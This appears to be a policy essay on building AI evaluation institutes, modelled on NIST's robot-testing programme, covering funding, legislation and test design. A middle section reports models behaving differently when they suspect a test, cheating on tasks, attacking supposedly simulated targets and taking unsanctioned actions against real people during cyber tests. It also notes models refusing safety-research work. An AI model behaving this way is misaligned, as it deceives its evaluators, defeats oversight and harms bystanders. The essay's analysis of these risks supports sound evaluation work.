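A sequestered test works only if the questions stay secret. If NIST sent them to a model on the developer's servers, the developer would receive a copy, so a company that won't give NIST its model would at least have to promise not to keep the questions. Information can also leak through the scores. If a company submits twenty slightly different models and advertises the best result, luck inflates that result, just as it does when an evaluator tries twenty prompts and reports the highest score.

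### The price of secrecy

Anyone who doubts a robot's result on a test staircase can build the same staircase and repeat the test. A sequestered test uses data that are withheld from the public, so nobody outside NIST can repeat it, except perhaps the organisation that provided the data. Publishing the method and the uncertainty helps, but readers still have to trust that the questions are relevant and the answers are correct.

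A benchmark's answer key is sometimes wrong. Researchers at Princeton University found marking errors in τ-bench, a public customer service benchmark. The errors made some agents look overconfident, because correct solutions they were sure of were marked wrong. When the researchers used only tasks without known errors, nearly every agent predicted its own success more accurately. They could check this because the benchmark was public.

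Secrecy doesn't prevent faulty marking either. The version of the security-flaw test that CAISI used was partly secret, but it still had the highest rate of successful cheating of the three. The developers of the public version had meanwhile closed several loopholes and explained the changes, which CAISI planned to adopt.

Evaluators can recover some outside scrutiny without releasing the whole test. They can publish the questions but keep the answers private, which the International Network lists as one way to reduce contamination. They can also run a public set of questions alongside a secret set of the same difficulty. If a model does much better on the public set, it was probably trained on those questions.

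Some tasks need less secrecy because the evaluator can make a new version for each test. NIST designs a new board for each of its factory robot competitions, and an evaluator can similarly give an agent new office files or a new piece of faulty software. The evaluator can then publish the test's design without revealing the answers, and other laboratories can build their own versions. This works better for practical tasks than for questions with one correct answer, and evaluators must again show that all the versions are equally hard.

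### What a score stands for

The test staircase looks and works like the stairs a robot will use in a building, but it is much harder to say what a set of graduate-level science questions represents. This is the problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures the quality it is meant to. The International Network asks evaluators to define that quality in advance, say what they have left out, and explain how the questions relate to real use.

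Rescue teams, which have a fairly short list of jobs, ranked their requirements for NIST. But a general-purpose model may draft a contract for one customer and debug software for the next, so no list of tests covers everything people will ask of it.

A person who passes a difficult exam can usually do easier work in the same subject, but an employer can't safely assume the same of a model. NIST estimated how difficult the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, were for 22 models. The estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. Some of the labels may be wrong, but the questions that are hard for models may also differ from those that are hard for people.

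Unlike the factory task boards, many AI tests lack a human baseline, as NIST acknowledges in its list of open questions. Because software is cheaper than human markers, evaluators may increasingly test abilities that software can mark. The network's guide recommends checking the automatic marks against human judgement on a sample of answers. In August 2026, NIST proposed TEVV-Athlon, a broader framework for assessing AI systems by their effects in the real world.

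AI test results go out of date much faster than robot test results. A fire department can rely on a robot's scores for as long as it keeps the robot in the same configuration, which may be years. AI developers release new models every few months and can change a model's serving settings in between. Tests also become too easy as robots and models improve. When every robot could climb a 35-degree staircase, testers could raise the angle to 40 degrees. A fixed set of questions can't be adjusted this way, so evaluators need new questions once the best models all score close to 100%.

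AISI also warns that as development speeds up, evaluators may struggle to find time for the checks that a reliable result requires. It cites the non-profit METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model's cheating significantly affected the results.

### Models that suspect a test

A robot on a stepfield tilts and slips the same way whether or not anyone is scoring it. The driver knows it is a test, but only tries harder as a result, which is what NIST wants. An AI model, however, may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this can mislead evaluators: a model can underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, or appear safer and more cooperative than it is.

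Britain's AISI returned to the problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

A model that wonders whether it is in a test may decide that it can't tell and carry on as usual. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure that comes closer to what evaluators need, which is the effect of that awareness on behavior. Anthropic looked at Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its own audits of the model and used an AI judge to score the evidence. In 43% of transcripts, awareness of a test seemed to have shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36%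 for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured such an effect in a small experiment. It used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, and compared runs with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and this comparison covers one task, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Findings of this kind can also go out of date quickly. Only four days earlier, peralice had reported that models often keep cheating when it is obvious that they are in a test.

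Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that imitates the conditions in which companies use a model. But realism is hard to verify because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The International Network says that measuring this unstated recognition is an open research problem.

Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. A model might explain an attack by saying it thought the victims were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this explanation in simulated cyber tests and found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were not real. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important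 evidence of a failure even if the model believed it was in a simulation. A clean result is harder to use if the model suspects a test, because it may show only how the model behaves when it thinks it is being watched.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The response robot tests measure capability. A person decides where the robot goes, so testers have no reason to ask whether it would drive into a crowd on its own. Evaluators of AI agents also need to measure propensity, which is how likely a model is to do something harmful without being asked.

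Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two Anthropic models often refused to engage with the work.

Elicitation serves a different purpose in tests of misbehavior than in tests of capability. In a capability test, a single genuine success proves that the model can do the task, so it makes sense to keep adjusting the prompt until it succeeds. If an evaluator keeps adjusting the prompt until a model misbehaves, the result usefully shows how easily someone can make it misbehave, but not how often it would do so in ordinary work.

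Driverless vehicles are the closest robot comparison because the danger is also a rare failure during normal use. The same 3/p rule applies, so if a model completes 300 test jobs without sabotage, the result shows with 95% confidence only that it sabotages fewer than 1% of such jobs. A company that gave it a million jobs could still be sabotaged nearly 10,000 times. Even the 1% limit assumes that the test jobs resemble the real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both.

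Finally, evaluators have to keep the test itself from causing harm. AISI (2026) acknowledged that in July 2026, models in its cyber tests took unsanctioned actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time before resuming most of its work around the start of October. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Removing that access makes a test safer and stops agents from looking up the answers, but the result is then weaker evidence of what the model could do for an attacker who is online.

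## Where should an AI evaluation institute sit, and who should pay for it?

An AI institute could be modelled on the response robot programme. NIST had no power over robot makers, and its test director had run the competition since 2000. The Department of Homeland Security paid for the tests because it needed to know what robots could do. Makers, responders and testers had equal representation on the committee that voted on the standards. The programme succeeded with all of these features, but some probably contributed little to its success.

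### Which parts of the design mattered

NIST's factory robot tests are a rough comparison, since they came from the same non-regulatory agency and also went to ASTM committees. An outside review, the National Academies' *An Assessment of Selected Research Programs and Goals of the Engineering Laboratory* (2025), found that the factory programme had sufficient facilities and strong representation in standards groups. Laboratories copied its tests, but no public record shows a factory choosing a robot because of them.

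The factory programme lacked a sponsor like the Pentagon's counter-bomb organisation, which paid for trials because it had to choose robots. The comparison is imperfect because factories can run their own trials, but this difference also suggests the tests succeeded mainly where a buyer needed to know which robot to choose and couldn't easily find out.

Equal seats on the committee seem to have given users less influence than the earlier work, when rescue teams listed their requirements and tried out the prototypes. Both robot buyers and drone pilots relied on tests that ASTM had not yet approved. An AI institute that copied the equal seats without that earlier work would probably miss most of the benefit.

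The effect of long-serving staff is hard to isolate, because the same director led the work throughout. His team plausibly kept the method going as sponsors changed. The American AI centre has had much less continuity. It lost two directors in 2026, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also notes the departure of Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety.

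NIST's lack of regulatory power probably made developers more willing to let their robots fail in front of its staff, but it didn't give anyone a reason to use the results. Among the factory tests, suppliers have the clearest reason to use the contact-force measurement, because it helps them show compliance with European machinery law.

### The cost of a plywood course and of a frontier model test

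According to NIST, the robot courses are cheap to build and a reliable robot can finish a full evaluation in less than a week. NIST gives no price for a full set of courses. Three testers would cost about $20,000 for the week at $350,000 a year each, which is IFP's figure for a technical employee at the AI centre and is probably high for a robot tester.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a much larger AI centre, still within the Commerce Department, would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. If it tested 30 models a year, the running costs would come to $2.2–5.2 million per model, more than a hundred times the $20,000 robot figure. This comparison overstates the gap, because the AI budget also covers research and emergency advice, while the robot figure leaves out the years NIST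 spent inventing the courses.

The plan calls for 80 to 150 technical staff. At IFP's rate they would cost $28–53 million a year, or between a third and two-fifths of the running costs. For computing, the Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Protecting those chips is harder. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them has the model. The plan therefore includes a facility that is cut off from outside networks and able to resist theft by a foreign government. Researchers cited in the plan think no existing data centre is secure enough. Without such a facility, the centre could not safely host the most capable models and would have to test them on the developers' own systems.

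Much evaluation can be done for far less than the cost of the larger centre. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a separate proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that computing for experiments on existing models would cost millions of dollars a year. IFP estimates that basic evaluations would cost $26 million a year, including staff.

An AI evaluation institute needs most of its funding again every year, whereas a sponsor could pay for the invention of the robot stair test and then leave. A fire department can copy the test staircase for the price of the timber and use it for years. An AI benchmark costs even less to copy because it is mostly files, but each new model requires further computing and skilled work to draw out its best performance, and often new questions.

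### Who pays, and who chooses the questions

The source of the money affects more than the size of the budget:

| Source | Independence | Continuity | Choice of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core appropriation from the legislature | Protects against tested firms, but not against the government | Fairly good, but depends on annual budgets | The institute chooses, within political instructions |
| Payment by agencies that need answers | Protects against tested firms, but not against the sponsor | Lasts as long as the sponsor's interest | The sponsor chooses, so each result has a user |
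| Fees from tested firms | Weak if firms can choose their tester, better if the law sets the fee | Good if payment is compulsory | Favours products whose makers pay |
| Donated money, apparatus or computing | Depends on the donor | Poor, since gifts often follow public attention | Favours the donor's interests |

The American centre depends mainly on a core appropriation, which can grow even when the budget of its parent, NIST, shrinks. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration wants to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. (These figures, from NIST's budget and planning offices, are each about $1 million higher than those usually reported.) The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. NIST's list of areas it plans to protect includes AI and cybersecurity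 but not robotics. An AI centre gains less from sitting inside a measurement body if the rest of that body is losing staff.

A core appropriation also comes with instructions on how to use the money. Gates and Szakal say the extra money would pay for tests of cyber and biological dangers and promote "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A director might have trouble defending a plan to spend most of it looking for faults in American models.

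Sponsor agencies gave the robot team its most useful questions, and Saidi credits Homeland Security with funding the drone tests too. But relying on sponsors for salaries is risky. The share of outside-funded work in the robot team's division fell sharply in the years before 2014, and a team that depended on sponsors for all its salaries would have to replace each one that left. The AI centre's federal loan is no safer, since the centre will normally have to repay it. A sensible mix would be a core budget for permanent staff and secure computing, plus agency funding for particular questions.

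The largest developers could afford the fees. If five of them shared the running costs of the proposed larger centre equally, each would pay $13–31 million a year. But if payment were voluntary, one dissatisfied company could remove a fifth of the budget by leaving. A compulsory fee would prevent this but would require a law. Foreign developers that release their models for anyone to download would have little reason to pay, so tests of Chinese models would still need public money.

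Makers of response robots supported the tests partly by supplying robots and expert drivers. This was fairly harmless because NIST owned the course and could run it without any one maker. An AI institute that relied on a developer for free computing would be more dependent, since the developer could reduce its access when the tests became inconvenient.

IFP proposes a charitable foundation for NIST, like those that support some other agencies. Such foundations have raised an average of $67 for every federal dollar they received. That figure compares donations with a small public contribution to the foundation, so it doesn't show that donations could replace an agency's own budget. IFP cites the foundation for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which raised nearly $600 million early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but an AI institute needs its testers before an emergency. The richest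 potential donors also include the companies the institute would be testing.

### The case for a measurement body

The best argument for NIST is probably that it cannot fine a company or block a release, so companies take less risk when they give it an unreleased model. Budd, the Republican senator who objected to the halt in publications, wrote that the centre's experts had become a "trusted resource" for leading American AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists also credits the centre with strong credibility in industry and government, which it earned on a small budget.

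OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. Few companies lobby to strengthen a body that examines them. OpenAI may respect the centre's work, but it may also not see the centre as much of a threat.

Early in Trump's second term, when the institute still had its original name, the Washington think tank Brookings published *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, which urged the administration to work with Congress to continue the institute's technical work. Brookings wanted an agency dedicated to testing what the latest models can do and how well their makers have reduced specific, realistic risks. This narrow technical task suits a measurement body.

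NIST also has experience turning tests into standards. Saidi reports that the robotics programme alone takes part in more than 20 committees at over ten standards organisations. The AI centre's staff work separately, but they can ask colleagues who have dealt with hostile ballots on proposed standards. An institute in a defence or intelligence agency would have fewer such colleagues and might find it harder to persuade foreign members that its proposals were neutral.

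There is also a case for the government running the tests itself, wherever the institute sits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a plan that relies on a new market of private assessors. It argues that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. But any requirement to pass a test before release would be only as strong as the testing centre's capacity to keep up with new models.

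### The case against

The federal pay cap is a serious obstacle to hiring AI researchers. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap that applies to most government employees, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its proposed national AI laboratory would avoid the cap by becoming a federally funded research and development centre, an organisation that works for the government under private management. The best-known example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, run by the California Institute of Technology. A full-scale AI laboratory might resemble the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year.

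The proposal points out that some researchers accept much lower pay at universities because they want to choose and publish their own work. This weakens the pay argument against NIST, but only if NIST lets them publish. The administration took away one of the centre's few advantages over industry when it halted the centre's public reports.

A privately managed laboratory would have its own problems. Recent ones took about 18 months to set up, and the proposal acknowledges complaints that the Energy Department has micromanaged its laboratories. The Commerce Department would still need its own experts to judge the laboratory's work. The laboratory's supporters therefore propose it as an addition to the centre.

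Secrecy is another difficulty, because testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may require information that few people at Commerce can see. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a version of the larger-centre plan by the Washington think tank IAPS, says Commerce cannot originate some top-secret computing work. It proposes using secure rooms and computers at the Energy and Defense departments.

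Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave a central task to agencies outside NIST. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd supports the NSA's role but wants the agency to work with the NIST centre.

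The NSA and the centre could divide this work as the robot programme did. The NSA would define the question and fund the work, as Homeland Security did, and the centre would develop the test method and publish whatever was safe to publish. But the most important cyber questions may also be the most secret, so outsiders might see only the easier tests.

NIST lacks power over companies, which helps it get access but also makes its findings easy to ignore. Transformer notes that neither federal agencies nor AI companies are legally required to listen to the centre. It reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for Defense), partly because Commerce's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. Energy has secure laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Charlie Bullock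 of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that it would be good if the United States could do what Britain's institute does.

The British institute has more influence than the American centre, though neither has a regulator's powers. The British institute's larger budget and closer government ties could explain much of the difference, so Britain's example doesn't show that the American centre needs those powers.

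Being part of NIST did not protect the American centre from political intervention in 2026. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to carry out policy in the public interest. Moving the centre to another department would do little to achieve that, since the president appoints the secretaries of other departments too. A legal duty to publish and a fixed term for the director would better protect the centre.

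### The House bill of June 2026

Congress has a bill that would settle some of these questions. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 a week later. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. Its main duties would be to:

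- test and improve the security of advanced AI systems, for example against data leaks and attempts to defeat their safeguards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers for classified or unclassified tests of risks to national and economic security;
- assess American systems and those of foreign adversaries, and compare their abilities;
- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, and find out whether companies adopt them.

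The House Science Committee added standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and assessments of AI systems that carry out AI research. The centre would have no regulatory powers. It would have to consult small businesses, academics and charities only where the director considered it appropriate, giving them a much weaker role than robot users, who had equal seats at ASTM.

The bill gives companies strong reasons to cooperate. The centre would need their consent to publish information they had provided, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. Developers could therefore reveal a weakness without giving regulators evidence, but regulators might learn nothing from the government's own best tests.

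The director could publish assessments but would not have to. Evaluators can test downloadable models without an agreement with their makers, so these models would remain the easiest to report on. The present imbalance between public reports on Chinese and American models could therefore continue.

Transformer argues that putting the centre into law would help protect it from a hostile administration. The centre would be harder to abolish, at least until the section expired five years after enactment, and its director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director through the head of NIST, and the text sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal. The Secretary could also study whether to move the centre out of NIST, though only to another part of Commerce.

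The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, which is below the administration's $28 million request. The authorisation allows Congress to provide the money but doesn't provide it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He conceded that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that caps new spending in such bills. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the committee's chairman said funding should perhaps exceed the proposed increases.

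The centre could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries no higher than the vice president's. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove that limit. Fifteen such experts would considerably strengthen a centre of the present size, but the larger centre described above would need at least 80 technical staff.

The bill then stalled. As of mid-November, the American Institute of Physics tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action after the committee vote. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Obernolte had also been working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would have given the centre $300 million over three years. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

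That bill takes a different approach to where the work belongs. It would have developers report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a statement from Trahan on Capitol Releases. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the text never mentions the existing centre and gives the new official nearly all the bill's responsibilities. The post is pessimistic about the centre but doubts that a new office would be better. A new office would have to recruit its own technical staff or take them from NIST.

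## What would make developers and buyers use an AI institute's tests?

An institute with a secure budget and good staff can still produce results that nobody uses. Robot makers took NIST's tests mainly because a buyer with money wanted the results. Drone pilots took them because their associations had made the tests part of training, and student teams took them because they wanted to compete. Each of these reasons applies to AI in some form, though usually less strongly. Legislatures are also considering compulsory evaluation for AI, a pressure that makers of response robots did not face.

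### Purchasing rules

The robot tests informed purchasing officers and also helped them defend their decisions. An official who wants to buy from one maker without inviting rival bids has to justify the choice, and NIST presents a prioritised list of tests as the first step in doing so. For each test, the buyer sets a goal and a minimum acceptable result, which shows makers how much of one ability they can give up to improve another or cut the price.

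A General Services Administration (GSA) contract clause for federal purchases of language models took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause gives the government the right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers worse.

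According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, which could help testers probe a model's safeguards.

But an agency can sign an AI contract under the GSA clause without using its right to test, whereas the Pentagon's counter-bomb organisation chose 27 tests to specify its scouting robots. Britain also seems to have no purchasing rule that requires tests by its AI Security Institute. This gap might be easy to fill. NIST already has an agreement with GSA and draft guidance on automated tests, so a contract could name the tests and set out what happens if the score falls.

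Suppose a model answers 90% of 400 questions correctly on delivery, and the developer then updates it. If the score drops to 88%, chance could easily explain the difference. If it drops to 84%, the agency would have grounds to ask for the old version back, because chance alone would rarely produce a drop of more than about 5 points. Without an agreed test, the contractor is the first to judge whether a change is material.

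It is more doubtful whether government spending is large enough to influence frontier developers. The counter-bomb organisation spent about $32 million on robots, which is a lot for a small robot maker. New York's new AI law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A $32 million contract would be about 6% of annual revenue for a developer at that threshold and 0.3% for one with $10 billion. Developers can also sell the same model to businesses and consumers around the world, so they can do without a federal customer.

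The history of the clause shows the limits of GSA's influence and what it could still obtain. In the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), GSA told contracting officers to put the clause into contracts for AI capabilities generally. After two rounds of comments, GSA limited the clause to cases where the government itself is buying AI. It also removed most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" and capped a contractor's liability for certain costs after a termination. Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) reports that some of the earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

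Yet GSA kept its right to test and strengthened its right to suspend, which in the June draft had lasted only until the contractor fixed the problem. Testing may be one of the easier things for a buyer to demand, since it costs a developer much less than redesigning a model. Developers would have more reason to comply if hospitals, banks and state governments asked for the same results, as the bomb squads around Washington did when they agreed on one list of tests.

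### Training and credentials

An AI institute could easily adapt NIST's scheme for rating robot drivers to rate people who use AI at work. If a developer's expert completes 40 of 50 office tasks with a model and a civil servant completes 28, the civil servant's score is 70% of the expert's, which would count as proficient in the bands NIST suggests for robot drivers.

Few employers have a reason to require such a certificate, however, because most people can use a chatbot without any training, whereas a bomb technician who can't control the robot may get someone killed. The certificate would also go out of date quickly, since a new model can make a learned way of writing prompts unnecessary within months, while a robot driver may use the same machine for years.

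Demand for qualified auditors is more likely and may come within weeks. On 3 December 2026, the chairs of the Trump administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of an earlier accord. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

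Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, so it has little reason to pick the strictest one. A credential from a public institute would at least show outsiders that the auditor is competent. The institute could give each auditor that applies a model with 20 planted weaknesses and count how many it finds. It could also ask two auditors to test the same downloadable model separately and then compare their results.

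Robot competitions trained test administrators in a similar way, but AI auditing has nothing comparable. Even a credential can't make an auditor independent, because a skilled firm that earns most of its income from one developer may still soften its findings.

### Competitions

Robot teams had few other places to compare their machines, whereas AI developers compete on public benchmarks every time they release a model. Another contest in mathematics or programming would give these developers little new. A public institute would do better to reward qualities that the usual rankings mostly leave out.

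One such quality is knowing when not to answer. On a test that counts only correct answers, a model loses nothing by guessing. Suppose a competition awards 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −k for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − k × (1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than k / (k + 1). With a penalty of k = 4, the model should answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 85 right would score 85 − 4 × 15 = 25. One that answers 75 questions and gets 72 right would score 72 − 4 × 3 = 60. The usual ranking would put the first model ahead, but someone who has to act on the answers without checking them might prefer the second.

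A competition could also score how well a model judges which requests to refuse. When Scale AI tested models on DualChem, its set of chemistry questions with both good and harmful uses, it expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Its research lead told FedScoop that "we actually don't see this dependency". If a competition gave points for answering low-risk questions helpfully as well as for refusing dangerous ones, no developer could win with a model that refused everything.

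The organisers would need new questions each year, just as NIST's factory robot contests need a new board.

A narrower contest might attract more users. NIST's Guardians of Forensic Evidence project concerns tools that detect deepfakes (fabricated images, video or sound). As of March 2026, NIST planned to release a first challenge kit that September, with tools, data and a scoring method. NIST says a lack of benchmarking and transparency has limited trust in the existing tools. Like bomb squads, forensic examiners have to choose a tool, and they may have to defend their choice in court.

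The largest developers might still stay away, because a poor public result could hurt a famous company more than a student team. But anyone can enter a downloadable model without its developer's help. If several of these models did well, a company that kept its own model out would have to explain why.

### An abstention mark for AI models

When a robot developer skips a NIST test or withholds the result, the robot's sheet is marked "ABSTAINED". AI buyers get no such warning, because developers choose what goes into their system cards. If a card has nothing on whether attackers can hijack an agent, a buyer cannot tell whether nobody ran the test or the model did badly.

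The missing information affects what developers publish. Suppose five models score 90, 80, 60, 40 and 20 on resistance to hijacking, and buyers know that all five developers have their results but see none of them. Buyers have no reason to expect more than the average, 58, from any model, so the three developers with higher scores gain by publishing. The two remaining scores average 30, which gives the developer with 40 a reason to publish too. Only the worst result is then unpublished, and buyers can guess that it is low. This works only if buyers know that the test exists and that somebody is withholding a result, which they would learn from the mark.

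An institute could apply it to a named model like this:

1. Publish the list of tests for a type of product, such as office agents, before testing any model.
2. Record the exact version and settings of the model.
3. Fill every line of its public sheet with a score or a mark.
4. Let the developer replace an abstention with a score later, and show how many attempts it took.

The sheet for a fictional agent might look like this:

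| Test | Model M, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Repairing software | 71% (±6 points) |
| Completing the same task ten times | 64% (±7 points) |
| Resisting hidden instructions in email | Abstained |
| Refusing dangerous requests in ten languages | Not yet tested |

"Not yet tested" means that the institute has lacked the time or resources to run the test, so this mark should not count against the developer. "Abstained" would cover both refusing the test and withholding the result, as it does for robots. Buyers would learn more from separate marks, but a company that expected to fail might then refuse the test.

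Developers might refuse because they would gain nothing by removing a mark that customers ignored. If customers took the mark seriously, a developer might lose sales over a test it considered irrelevant to its product. Its lawyers might also worry that investors or courts would treat the word as an admission.

Publishing sheets only for developers that work with the institute would also be unfair, because they would look worse than rivals that never gave it access. The institute could avoid this by publishing a sheet for every widely sold model, since it needs nobody's permission to state that it has no result. But developers give the American centre early access voluntarily, and an offended developer could stop doing so. The House bill on the centre would also require a company's consent before the centre published information the company had supplied.

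The mark would not suit tests of dangerous abilities, because a high score on them is a bad result and publishing it could help an attacker choose a model. For these tests, the institute could state on the sheet only that it had completed the test and was keeping the result confidential.

A large buyer can insist on all this more easily than the institute can. If GSA asked every bidder for a completed sheet, a developer could still decline, but it would be refusing a request from a potential customer.

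### What federal and state laws would require

Three federal proposals from autumn 2026 would make evaluation a matter of law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and allow the government to block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Who would evaluate | What else it would require |
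|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Compliance with government safety standards |

None of these proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties. They published an outline on 19 November (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is also the most demanding, since its evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. The government would need many more testers. Five at each of the six companies in the White House accord would make 30, slightly more than the American centre's regular funding of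 $10 million could pay for.

The other two bills would leave most testing to private organisations. A public institute could then develop the methods and check the verifiers, which is close to what NIST did for robots. Under the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, someone would also have to decide what result is good enough, because a test method has no pass mark.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That would remove one obvious use for an auditor's credential.

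State law has moved faster. The Paypers summarises the rules in California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the audit requirement in Illinois:

| State law | Evaluation or audit | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published safety framework | Within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety framework | Within 72 hours |
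| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Annual independent audit from 2028 | – |

A safety framework is a company's own account of how it will test for and control serious risks. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California's choices in carrying out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. An auditor in Illinois will need an accepted way to check a company's work, and a published NIST method would be an obvious choice even if the law didn't name it. The British wiring standard became important in much the same way.

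### Incident reports

Evaluators can use incident reports to decide what to test next. If an agent uses a password it was never meant to have, an institute can recreate the situation and test every other agent in it. NIST already uses crash records to help choose driving scenarios.

The reports are much less useful for comparing companies if they leave out the amount of use. The federal crash reports, for example, omit mileage. Suppose one AI developer reports 12 incidents in 2 million agent tasks and another reports 30 in 60 million. The second has more incidents but only 0.5 per million tasks, compared with 6 for the first.

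Tasks are also a poorer unit than miles, because one task may take an agent a minute and another two days. Hours of agent work might be a better measure. A car crash is hard to overlook, but a company may never notice that an agent has changed the wrong file, so a developer that monitors its agents carefully could report more incidents than a careless one. Companies should therefore report how they found each problem.

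An institute without regulatory powers could help by defining what counts as an incident and how to measure use. NIST has already published NIST AI 800-4, a document on monitoring AI after release.

### Can standards keep up with the models?

The stepfield test took six years to get from competition use to an ASTM standard. A developer that released a model every four months would release 18 in that time. Even a law can be slow on this scale. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, by which time the same developer would have released four more models. (The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.)

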